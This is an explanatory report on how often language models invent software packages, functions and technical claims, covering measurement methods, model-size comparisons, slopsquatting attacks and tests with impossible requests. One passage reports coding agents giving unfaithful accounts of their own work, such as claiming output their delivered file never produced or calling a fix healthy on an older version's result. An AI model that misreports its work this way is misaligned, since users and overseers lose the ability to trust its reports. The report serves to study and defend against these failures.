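# Do frontier language models hallucinate less in coding and software architecture, and is the cause training or guardrails?

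## What do hallucination, training and guardrails mean in software work?

Large language models generate text by predicting what comes next, and developers use them to write code, plan systems and carry out whole programming tasks. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for output that relies on something that does not exist, such as a software package nobody published, a function missing from a real library or a test run that never took place. There is no single answer to whether frontier models (the most capable general models available at a given date) hallucinate less than smaller ones, because "hallucination" covers several kinds of failure and researchers count them in different ways.

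Suppose a developer on a deadline asks for code that loads settings from a file with the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`. npm is a public registry from which JavaScript developers install packages by name, as Python developers do from PyPI. It has no package with that name. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested this request on 17 models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2 is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the provider's service. Its response contained an install command, a usage example, a list of configuration options, a TypeScript version and a security tip about keeping the settings file out of version control. The model made up every line that mentions the package. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this request.

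### Hallucination, error and insecure code

Dasu and colleagues separate code hallucination from code error by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. A quicksort routine with a wrong boundary is a code error, because the algorithm is real, the task has a solution, and changing one condition fixes it. Debugging cannot fix a dependency on `dotenv-vault-lite`, because someone has to replace the package itself, so it is a code hallucination. The term also covers statements about code that cannot be true, such as a claim that a program factors numbers in polynomial time by a named method nobody ever devised.

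*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Typing `pritn` for `print` is a mistake, while calling a function `calculateSquareRoot()` that the library never had is a hallucination. The review adds that hallucinations often come with high confidence, but this is less useful for sorting cases because a reader cannot see confidence in a line of code. Its catalogue of hallucinations is also wider, including, for example, a slow algorithm written for a task that needed a fast one. Everything in such a program exists, so the debugger test would class it as an error. A hallucination rate based on this catalogue therefore includes failures that other researchers would count as bugs.

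Some cases are borderline, such as when a model chooses a real function that is wrong for the purpose. Dasu and colleagues treat this as an error if the function could meet some reading of the requirement, and as a hallucination if the model claims the function does something it does not.

The distinction matters for measurement because a failed test looks the same in both cases. Some hallucinations pass every test because the code runs and only the accompanying claim is false. So a model that writes fewer bugs does not necessarily hallucinate less.

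Insecure code is a separate problem, since a model that never invents a package can still write vulnerable programs. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, study programs that pass functional tests but fail security tests. One persistent example is log injection, in which a program writes outside input to a log without neutralising line breaks, so an attacker can forge log entries. The logging library is real, the program works, and a debugger could fix the flaw without replacing anything. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) traces such flaws to open-source training code, which contains both secure and insecure practices.

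Hallucinated package names are also a security risk, because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and put malware behind it, a technique known as slopsquatting. When Dasu and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3, a 2026 open-weight model, about a nonexistent package for cleaning user-supplied HTML, its answer attributed the package to Microsoft. A reader who trusts that attribution has little reason to check the registry before installing.

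### What models invent

Package hallucination is the easiest kind to count, because a registry either has the name or does not. Studies measure it in two ways. Dasu and colleagues plant a fictional name in the request and check whether the model notices. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gives models ordinary programming questions and checks which package names they produce unprompted. Churilov counts a name as hallucinated if it was not in the registry when the model produced it, even if someone registered it later. Some names that look invented are correct. For example, Python programmers write `import yaml` to use the package registered as PyYAML. Churilov excludes such mismatches where a published mapping identifies them.

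Invented functions and options are harder to catch because the package they supposedly belong to can be real. Gao and colleagues give the example of `np.linear_regression`, which does not exist in the Python library NumPy. In the Dasu study, gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, was asked to use a fictional Rust compiler setting. Its answer called the setting unstable, gave commands for installing the experimental toolchain it supposedly needed, and included a troubleshooting table. A registry lookup would not catch such errors, so someone has to compile the code or check the documentation.

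Even compiling the code may not expose a false technical claim. When asked to rely on a guarantee about how Intel processors write 64 bytes to memory, gpt-oss 120B made up a quotation from the Intel manual that supplied the guarantee, and built a data structure on it. Such code can use only real instructions and run without errors on a developer's machine, because the error is in the guarantee stated in the comments or the explanation.

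A model can also invent parts of a design. The Dasu benchmark includes requests for connections between systems that do not exist, and for impossible distributed data stores. One example is a store that stays consistent and available when the network between its machines breaks, which the CAP theorem rules out. The matching solvable request is for a store that gives up availability. Gao and colleagues add "structural hallucinations", valid code that violates the intended design or misuses an architectural pattern. This category is the least precise, because reviewers can disagree about the intended design, and checking the code against a compiler or registry can't resolve the disagreement.

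Finally, a model working as a coding agent may give a false account of its own work. Coding agents work in steps with tools such as a terminal or a file reader, then report back. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, reported that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, although the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. Besides invented claims, that figure includes plain slips and claims that went further than the records supported, whether or not they later proved false. In one case, an agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14. More often,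 the agent had done real work but drew an unsupported conclusion from it. For example, one agent declared a fix "deployed and healthy" in production when the healthy result belonged to an older version.

### From training to the delivered answer

Five stages shape what a user finally reads, and any of them can change how often hallucinations appear.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection and picks up programming languages, libraries and naming habits. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this stage would produce errors even if the collection contained none. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not seen the date can only produce a plausible one. Package names are partly like birthdays, because a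 model cannot tell from the spelling of `dotenv-vault-lite` that nobody published it.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers typically train it on example instructions and responses, then reward the outputs that people prefer. The model can learn refusal (declining a request) and abstention (saying it does not know, or leaving the answer out, instead of guessing). It can also learn to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so a developer who optimises for those scores rewards guessing.

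A trained model produces an answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, and a separate procedure picks one. That procedure can always take the most probable candidate or allow some randomness. It can also exclude candidates that would break a required format, as Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) explain in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*. Format rules guarantee only valid syntax, so a correctly formatted install command can still name a package that doesn't exist. An instruction in the prompt, such as to answer only when confident, also shifts the probabilities without changing the model's parameters, or weights.

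Tools add information that the model's weights may lack, without changing the weights. With retrieval, software looks up documents or records and gives them to the model before it answers. A coding agent can also run the install command, read the error message and try again, alternating between generation and tool use many times before the user sees anything.

The last stage is the set of controls around the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that most production systems use one filter to check the prompt and another to check the response, each requiring a separate run of a guard model. These are usually safety filters, which look for harmful or forbidden content. The categories Ramnauth and colleagues list for such tools include self-harm, hate speech and sexual content, and a recommendation of `dotenv-vault-lite` fits none of them. A factual check instead tests the output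 against an outside record such as the npm registry.

Writers disagree about how many of these stages the word "guardrail" covers. Ramnauth and colleagues include training that teaches a model to refuse. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, places guardrails among external aids, beside knowledge bases and human control. Here, the word has the narrower meaning of a control outside the weights that blocks, replaces or checks input or output. A learned refusal counts as training, because counting it as both would make it impossible to tell whether training or guardrails made the difference. Someone who downloads a model also gets its learned refusals but not the provider's filters. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card* treats the two separately, warning that determined attackers could use further training to get around the models' safety refusals,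 and that some developers will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own services.

### Three rates, one set of responses

Published hallucination rates also differ in what they divide by what. Churilov uses two for packages:

*Mention-level rate = hallucinated package names ÷ all package names given*

*Generation-level rate = responses with at least one hallucinated package ÷ all responses, refusals included*

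In this study, a refusal is any response that declines the request or contains no usable code. It adds no package names, so it lowers the generation-level rate without changing the mention-level rate.

The third comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put short factual questions to models that have no tools, software engineering being one of six subject areas. A grading model sorts each response into one of four classes. If the correct value is 24.8, then "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. With *i* for incorrect, *p* for partially correct and *a* for not attempted:

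*AA hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)*

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate describes what a model does when it fails to give a fully correct answer but doesn't measure how often that happens. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of the test, keeps this definition.

For comparison, this example applies the AA formula to ten hypothetical responses to ten requests for code, although the real test uses factual questions rather than programming tasks.

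| Outcome | Responses | Package names given | Hallucinated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Partially correct | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Incorrect, with an invented package | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Refused or abstained | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 2 |

The mention-level rate is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. The generation-level rate is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The AA hallucination rate is 2 ÷ (1 + 2 + 2), or 40%.

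The rates can also move in different directions. Suppose a better-informed model answers eight of the requests correctly, naming two real packages each time, and gives the same two incorrect responses as before. Its mention-level rate falls slightly, to 2 ÷ 22 or about 9%, and its generation-level rate stays at 20%. Its AA hallucination rate rises to 2 ÷ 2, or 100%, because it now guesses whenever it does not have the answer. If the original model had instead given two more incorrect responses of the same kind in place of its two refusals, all three rates would rise, to about 15%, 40% and 80%.

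The ranking of real models can also reverse depending on which rate is used. Of the five models Churilov tested in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the highest mention-level rate, 5.02%, and the lowest generation-level rate, 2.15%. It refused 31.51% of the prompts. Churilov ran it at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, so it may refuse a different share in ordinary use.

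## Do frontier models invent fewer software packages?

Large models appear to invent fewer packages than small open-weight ones, but there is no clear sign that frontier models have improved since 2024. In a 2024 test, 3.59% of the packages GPT-4 Turbo named did not exist. When Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in 2026, the lowest rate was 3.63%. Small models ranged from 16% to 48% in another 2026 test, but it asked for packages in a different way, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

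### The 2024 baseline

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, accepted at USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested 16 models on 19,200 programming requests per language and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Three were commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo). The other 13 were open-weight models such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral, which the researchers ran in compressed form, as people with ordinary hardware often do.

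About half the requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the rest, the researchers had Llama 2 70B write a programming task to fit the description of each of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm.

Because import names and package names can differ, as with `yaml` and PyYAML, Spracklen and colleagues ignored import statements and collected package names in three other ways. They took names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code required. They also gave each model the original request again and asked which packages the task would need. Any name missing from lists of PyPI and npm packages dated 10 January 2024 counted as a hallucination.

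The commercial models hallucinated 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open-weight models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, GPT-4 came next with 4.05%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 5.76%. In total, the 16 models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 did not exist.

Model size alone does not explain this gap. The best open-weight model, at 13.63%, was the 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek Coder, the smallest model in the test. The 6.7-billion and 33-billion-parameter versions did worse. OpenAI's models also differed from the open-weight models in training data and post-training, and either could account for much of the gap.

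Models with low rates named fewer different packages and mostly kept to well-known ones, which may partly explain why they invented fewer. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the inventions, because some models could recognise many of their own when asked. The researchers gave four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had made up themselves. CodeLlama called most names valid.

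Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 1 increased the OpenAI models' rates of invented packages only slightly. At the maximum of 2, GPT-3.5 reached 31.8% and GPT-4 reached 8.9%. Restricting the models to their more probable next words raised rates slightly. An invented name is often the continuation with the highest probability, so excluding unlikely words does not remove it.

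Removed packages explain few of the invented Python names, as only 0.17% belonged to packages that PyPI had removed. Confusion between languages was more common, as 8.7% of the names were real packages on npm, the JavaScript registry.

### The same prompts in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov ran the Spracklen prompts on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3.2. The test produced 199,840 responses. Churilov describes all five as frontier models, although Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are the smaller, cheaper members of their families.

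The figures come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026, which replaced the old package lists with checks against the live registries. Churilov looked up each name using two methods per registry, then repeated both lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups failed to find it. For packages that existed, Churilov compared the creation date with the time of the model's response.

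| Model | Mention-level rate | Python only | JavaScript only | Generation-level rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

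The two language columns are mention-level rates.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is the only open-weight model tested, and its mention-level rate is statistically indistinguishable from those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. In 2024, open-weight models averaged four times the rate of commercial models. Publishing a model's weights evidently does not cause it to invent packages. But DeepSeek-V3.2 is a very large model, and Churilov warns that smaller open-weight models may still have rates like those of 2024. There is also some doubt about which model answered, because DeepSeek's service does not let users select a fixed version, and some responses during the test were labeled as coming from a newer model, `deepseek-v4-flash`.

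The rates of 3.59% in 2024 and 3.63% in 2026 are weaker evidence of a plateau than they look. Although the two tests used the same prompts, they collected package names differently. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues rejected import statements and asked the models directly which packages were required. Asking may produce names that a model would never have put in its code, so the difference in method could hide a modest change in either direction.

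Churilov's prompts may also have been too easy. They went online in January 2025, so the developers of the 2026 models could have included them in training data, which would lower the rates, and Churilov did not write new prompts to check. The topics are also old, since every question or package dates from 2023 or earlier. Each half of the collection separates topics that were popular in 2023 from older ones, and all five models had higher rates on the 2023 topics. For Stack Overflow questions, the combined rates were 3.10% on 2023 topics and 2.28% on older ones. For the tasks that Llama 2 wrote, they were 5.44% and 4.79%. The 2024 models also did worse on 2023 topics, and one explanation then was that these topics were too recent for the training data. That is less convincing for models released two years later. Perhaps there is less public writing about newer packages, in which case questions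 about the packages of 2026 would produce higher rates than any in the table.

Haiku 4.5 invented packages less often than Sonnet 4.6, its larger relative. Refusals do not explain this, because Haiku refused far fewer requests and still had the lower generation-level rate. But the mention-level rates differ by less than half a percentage point. Churilov's test found this difference significant (p = 0.012), but the test treats every mention as independent, even though one response can contain several names and the same invented names recur across responses. Only 17.6% of the names that either model invented came from both. Churilov suggests post-training as a possible cause but could not test it.

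All five models invented packages at a higher rate in Python than in JavaScript. The 2024 result was the reverse, with averages of 21.3% for JavaScript and 15.8% for Python. Churilov tentatively attributes the higher Python rates to more varied naming conventions, which give a model more ways to assemble a plausible wrong name. But which language has the higher rate may depend on the method as much as on the models, because other studies that compare the two languages also have conflicting results.

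There seems to be no published test of package hallucination in models newer than these five, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Churilov kept GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting and ran Anthropic's two models without extended thinking. None of the five had tools.

### The names that every model invents

Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in the test but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363), so a large part of the frontier rate comes from mistakes the models share.

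Of the invented names that every model gives, 54, more than half, are one character away from a registered package. In 2024, only 13.4% of invented Python package names were within two characters of a real one. The names that every model gives look more like common confusions with real packages than free invention.

Churilov proposes that models share invented names because tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname, and all model developers train on much the same public text. For example, `@ember/service` looks like a JavaScript package but is a module inside the main package of the web framework Ember. If this explanation is right, the shared names come from pretraining, and better post-training at one company would not remove them from other companies' models. It remains a hypothesis because nobody has traced the names to particular training documents.

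In 2024, by contrast, 81% of invented names appeared in only one model's output. That figure covers 16 models of very different quality, so it doesn't establish that models have since become more alike. Churilov found one close pair, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 of the 1,005 names that either invented. The overlap could reflect shared training data or similar naming habits.

### How much does size matter?

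*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent figures for small models. The researchers tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 requests for each language from descriptions of popular packages. The eight models had to reply with only a list of packages in square brackets, and the researchers checked the names against registry snapshots from March 2026.

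Without any defence, the mention-level rates ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model. Three families had two sizes each, which allows comparison between models with a similar origin. The table also includes a second figure from the same test, the average of the rates calculated for each request.

| Family and sizes | Mention-level rate, smaller to larger | Fall in points | Average rate per request, smaller to larger | Fall in points |
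|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 39.2% to 20.9% | 18.3 | 21.9% to 20.2% | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3, 1 and 4 billion | 38.2% to 18.4% | 19.8 | 24.2% to 18.1% | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 and 3 billion | 47.9% to 27.6% | 20.3 | 30.0% to 23.9% | 6.1 |

Long lists account for much of the large falls in the mention-level rate. The smallest Qwen model named 100,896 packages, over three times as many as its larger relative, and the longest lists also contained the highest share of invented names. When every request has equal weight, the larger model's advantage shrinks to between two and six points. The per-request average is also biased, because it counts a reply with no packages as zero and so favours models that name few, such as DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which gave only about one per request. Larger models still do better on both measures, but a developer who asks a single question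 would notice less difference than the headline figures imply.

Model size is a poor predictor of how often models from different families invent packages. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a rate of 29.7%, compared with 18.4% for Gemma 3 with 4 billion.

In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar tendency in 11 models. They used garak, a tool with probes designed to make models name nonexistent packages, and measured the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package. Larger models had lower rates, and so did models with higher scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Because larger models usually have better training data and higher benchmark scores, these correlations can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. JavaScript had lower rates than Python in this study and later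 in Churilov's. In the Djire test, JavaScript's rate was lower than Python's for three models, higher for four and equal for one.

The small models' rates of 16% to 48% and Churilov's 4% to 5% come from tests too different to show how many times more packages the small models invent. Churilov's models wrote code, and a good answer might use only what comes with the language, while the models in the Djire test had to produce only package names. The Djire prompts also all came from package descriptions, which gave higher rates than Stack Overflow questions in Churilov's test. Two of the four languages in the Djire test were Ruby and Rust, which had some of the highest rates.

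DeepSeek Coder 1.3B appears in both the 2024 and the 2026 test, and comparing its results suggests how much such choices can matter. Spracklen and colleagues measured a rate of 13.63% across Python and JavaScript, while Djire and colleagues measured 35.6% in Python and 30.0% in JavaScript. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and Spracklen's team ran it in compressed form, but the gap is as large as the supposed effect of scale. Results for GPT-4 also differed between tests. Spracklen and colleagues reported a rate of 4.05%, but an earlier test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado had found 22.2%.

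Some gap between small and large models probably remains after allowing for all this. Mistral 7B, the best of the small models, had rates of 12.4% in Python and 7.6% in JavaScript. In each language, that is more than double the highest rate among Churilov's five models. A fair comparison would give small and large models the same prompts in the same month and use the same rules to extract package names.

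### Errors in the counting

Several kinds of correct code can be miscounted as hallucinations when a study looks up package names in a registry. Python's standard-library modules, such as `os`, `math` and `json`, come with the language and do not appear on PyPI, so a study that checks only that registry will count them as hallucinations. Djire and colleagues measured this overcount by scoring the same output with and without a list of standard-library modules. Under ordinary conditions, leaving out the list raised the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. With one of the defences they tested, the overcount reached 9.4 percentage points. In Ruby it stayed at 2.5 points or less.

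Djire and colleagues say that this error has inflated the rates in earlier studies. It cannot have added much to the 2024 figures for the best commercial models, since GPT-4 Turbo's entire rate was 3.59%. It could have added more to the open-weight models' higher rates, making the 2024 gap look wider than it was, but the size of that effect can't be calculated from the published totals. Churilov checked the 2026 test for the same error and found no standard-library modules among the supposed hallucinations.

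The largest correction in Churilov's test was to import names. Earlier versions of the paper had counted them as invented packages when they differed from the registered name. For Haiku 4.5, the count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098 in the fourth version. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old list, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. The rates of all five models fell by about a fifth.

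Some errors of this kind remain because the table Churilov used to match import names to packages covers only about 1,157 common cases. Rarer ones still count as invented packages. This affects only Python and may explain a little of its higher rate. Churilov's software could also undercount invented packages, because it read only the first package in each `pip install` command and ignored other installation tools.

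A registry check also accepts real packages that are wrong for the job. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a developer who asks for a Python tool to extract tables from PDF files and needs `tabula-py`. A model may instead suggest `pip install tabula`, which is a real PyPI package, but one that formats text tables and was last released in 2012. Schipper also looked up four names that a research paper had presented as typical inventions and found all four on PyPI. Real but unsuitable packages don't count as package hallucinations, so the rates in this section understate how often a model names the wrong package.

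### Slopsquatting

Invented packages are more than a minor nuisance that causes failed installations, because an attacker can publish a real package under the invented name. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to a note in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

The attack takes little skill, as the Spracklen team explained in a short article for USENIX. An attacker asks a model ordinary programming questions, notes which packages in its answers do not exist, and publishes malicious code under one of those names. The code then reaches any user who asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package. PyPI and npm let anyone with an email address publish a package, and neither reviews first uploads. Generating all the model responses in Churilov's study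 cost about $1,160, which gives an idea of the attacker's budget.

The attack depends on the model repeating an invented name. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back, so an attacker can find the persistent names by rerunning a prompt.

Developers do install such packages. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* recounts how Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending an install command for a nonexistent package and uploaded a harmless one under the same name, which developers then installed. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered `react-codeshift`, a name that coding agents had repeatedly written into their code. 張 (2026) explains in *幽靈依賴* that it combines the names of two real tools, `react-codemod`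 and `jscodeshift`. Agents increase the risk because they can run the install command themselves before anyone has read the name.

Churilov has the best data on how often people register invented names, partly because an accident made it possible to compare published names with unpublished ones. On 30 April 2026, Churilov accidentally uploaded a private list of the names that all five models shared to a public repository, where it stayed until 7 November. Over roughly six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. They registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the other 2,178, so the two rates were almost the same. A stricter comparison of names with similar length and frequency found no registrations among 87 published names and two among 101 unpublished ones. Publication evidently did not cause a large increase in registrations, although the groups were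 too small to detect a slight effect.

Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so not every registration is an attack. One of the 25 packages had contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not examine the files in the other 22, so the share that is malicious is unknown.

Attackers have meanwhile used such names on a larger scale. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that a single campaign placed nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours in August 2026. The packages infected Windows, macOS and Linux machines as soon as a project imported them, and installed one program to steal data and another to control the computer remotely. Their names resembled those that models invent, but this does not prove that any model had suggested them. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet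 Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers had used a related technique a month earlier to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

Models can also keep suggesting a malicious package after a registry has taken it down. At least 23 of the names that the five models Churilov tested gave in April 2026 had hosted malware. Ten were on PyPI, which had deleted the packages, and 13 were on npm, which had replaced them with placeholders.

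## Do larger models admit more often what they do not know or cannot do?

Larger open-weight models recognise impossible tasks more often than smaller ones, but most still go along with a request that names a nonexistent package or feature. On factual questions, larger models answer more questions correctly but do not reliably guess less. The test of impossible requests did not include closed frontier models, so the evidence on these models comes only from factual questions.

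### Requests that nobody can satisfy

The `dotenv-vault-lite` request is one of 270 that Dasu and colleagues wrote by hand. The requests cover six programming languages, and each comes with a note explaining what is wrong with it.

Some of the requests are impossible in theory because they conflict with a proven result or contradict themselves. One is for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream, using a fixed amount of memory however many items arrive. Others involve things that sound plausible but do not exist, such as the npm package `express-fastrouter` or an invented header file for the encryption library OpenSSL. The rest include misspelled package names, JavaScript libraries requested in Python, and classic problems changed so that the textbook answer is wrong.

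The researchers also wrote 91 solvable requests as controls, each a small edit of an impossible one. For example, one impossible request is for guaranteed agreement between machines on a network with no limit on message delays, even if a machine crashes. The solvable version, which known algorithms can handle, allows timeouts and assumes that delays eventually stay within some limit. A model that refused everything would do badly on the controls.

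Seventeen open-weight models, from 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, each answered every request once, producing 6,137 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged each response using the researchers' note. A response that said the task was impossible but supplied the code anyway counted as a hallucination, while one that corrected a misspelled name and used the real package counted as correct.

To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 138 responses by hand and agreed with it on 94% of them. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researcher reconsidered every label that differed from the judge's before calculating it. Most of the remaining disagreements were over controls in which a model used a real package but invented one of its functions.

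Overall, 54% of the responses to the 270 requests were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The other 15% were sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled name. CodeLlama 7B, a 2023 model, had the highest hallucination rate (90%), and MiniMax-M3 had the lowest (23%).

The models almost never refused a request they could have met. Only one of the 1,547 responses to the controls was a wrongful refusal, and it came from MiniMax-M2.7. The refusals in this test were therefore responses to a particular problem rather than a sign of general caution. Closed models may behave differently, since GPT-5.4-mini refused almost a third of ordinary programming requests in Churilov's test.

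### Famous theorems and unknown names

How much model size helps depends on what is wrong with the request. The table shows the hallucination rates that Dasu and colleagues found for three groups of models.

| Parameters | Models | All 270 requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent entities | npm and Rust packages only | Typos and other mixed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
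| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% | 34% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% | 10% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% | 13% |

The hallucination rate falls by 52 percentage points from the smallest group of models to the largest on theoretical impossibilities, and by 27 on nonexistent entities. Across individual models, the correlation between size and hallucination is strong for theoretical impossibilities (−0.71, p = 0.002). It is weaker for nonexistent entities and could be due to chance (−0.47, p = 0.059).

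A likely reason for the difference is that textbooks and lecture notes explain the famous impossibility results, so a larger model has more opportunity to learn them. Hardly any text states that `express-fastrouter` does not exist. To object, a model would have to recall the real packages well enough to recognize that this one is not among them, or question unfamiliar names. The results within the theoretical family fit this explanation. The models did relatively well on familiar topics such as security myths and the known limits of machine learning, but all 17 hallucinated when asked to implement the "Hirsch-Tanaka succinct suffix DAG", a made-up method for indexing text.

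The models caught obvious mistakes much more often. They hallucinated on 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, compared with 94% of requests for a correctly spelled but fictional npm package. The rate for fictional packages was 87% in Rust, 63% in Python and 33% in Java. Churilov found that when models chose the names themselves, they invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, so models that rarely invent packages in a language may still accept fictional ones named in a request.

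A model can name mostly real packages and still fail to notice when a user names a fictional one. In Churilov's test, only 2.93% of the JavaScript packages DeepSeek-V3.2 named did not exist, but in the Dasu test it accepted all 22 fictional npm and Rust packages. A developer who asks it an open question therefore has a good chance of getting real packages, but one who pastes in the name of a nonexistent package from an old ticket will probably get instructions for using it.

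### Size, age and training

The groups in the table differ in compression as well as size. The 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters ran with compressed weights, which can make a model less capable, and the five largest ran at full precision. Compression can't explain most of the improvement, though, because 35 of the 52 points gained on theoretical impossibilities came between the small and middle groups, which both used compressed weights.

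The models' age is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the four smallest date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. Developers changed their training data and methods over those years, so some of the apparent benefit of size could come from newer training.

Comparing models from the same family removes part of this problem, but the results differ between the two available pairs. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, both from 2025, had the same overall hallucination rate of 46%. The larger model hallucinated slightly less on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but not on nonexistent entities (80% against 79%). Dasu and colleagues consider this their cleanest comparison because the two models share a training recipe.

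The gpt-oss comparison has its own weaknesses. Only the smaller model ran with compressed weights. The models are also closer in size than their names suggest, because each uses only a fraction of its parameters at each step, 3.6 billion in the smaller and 5.1 billion in the larger.

In the 2024 Qwen2.5-Coder family, the 7-billion-parameter model hallucinated on 69% of the requests and refused 18%, while the 32-billion-parameter model hallucinated on 37% and refused 48%. Both models ran compressed, with all parameters in use. Size probably helps, at least among small models, but it doesn't help in every family.

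Models of similar size also differ widely. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated on 29% of the requests, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on 37%, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B on 68%. All three are open-weight models that ran with compressed weights, so their training is the most likely cause of the differences. Gemma 4 also hallucinated less often than DeepSeek-V3.2 (53%), which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

Training a model to reason at length before answering does not guarantee more refusals. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B refused only 14% of the requests. MiniMax-M3, also a reasoning model, was the only one to do much better on nonexistent entities, with a rate of 31%, but it still accepted half of the fictional npm and Rust packages.

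Another drawback of MiniMax-M3's caution was that it sometimes gave no answer. On 28 of the 361 requests, including eight of the solvable ones, it was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens (word fragments). When the researchers reran those requests with a limit eight times as high, the model finished 23 and reached the new limit on the other five. The main results count unfinished responses as hallucinations, which adds about five points to MiniMax-M3's rate. This choice is debatable because a missing answer cannot mislead anyone about a package.

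None of this shows how the best current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, would respond. They are far more capable than most of the 17 models, but the gap between theorems and package names persists from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, so it may well persist in them too.

### Wording and half-hearted warnings

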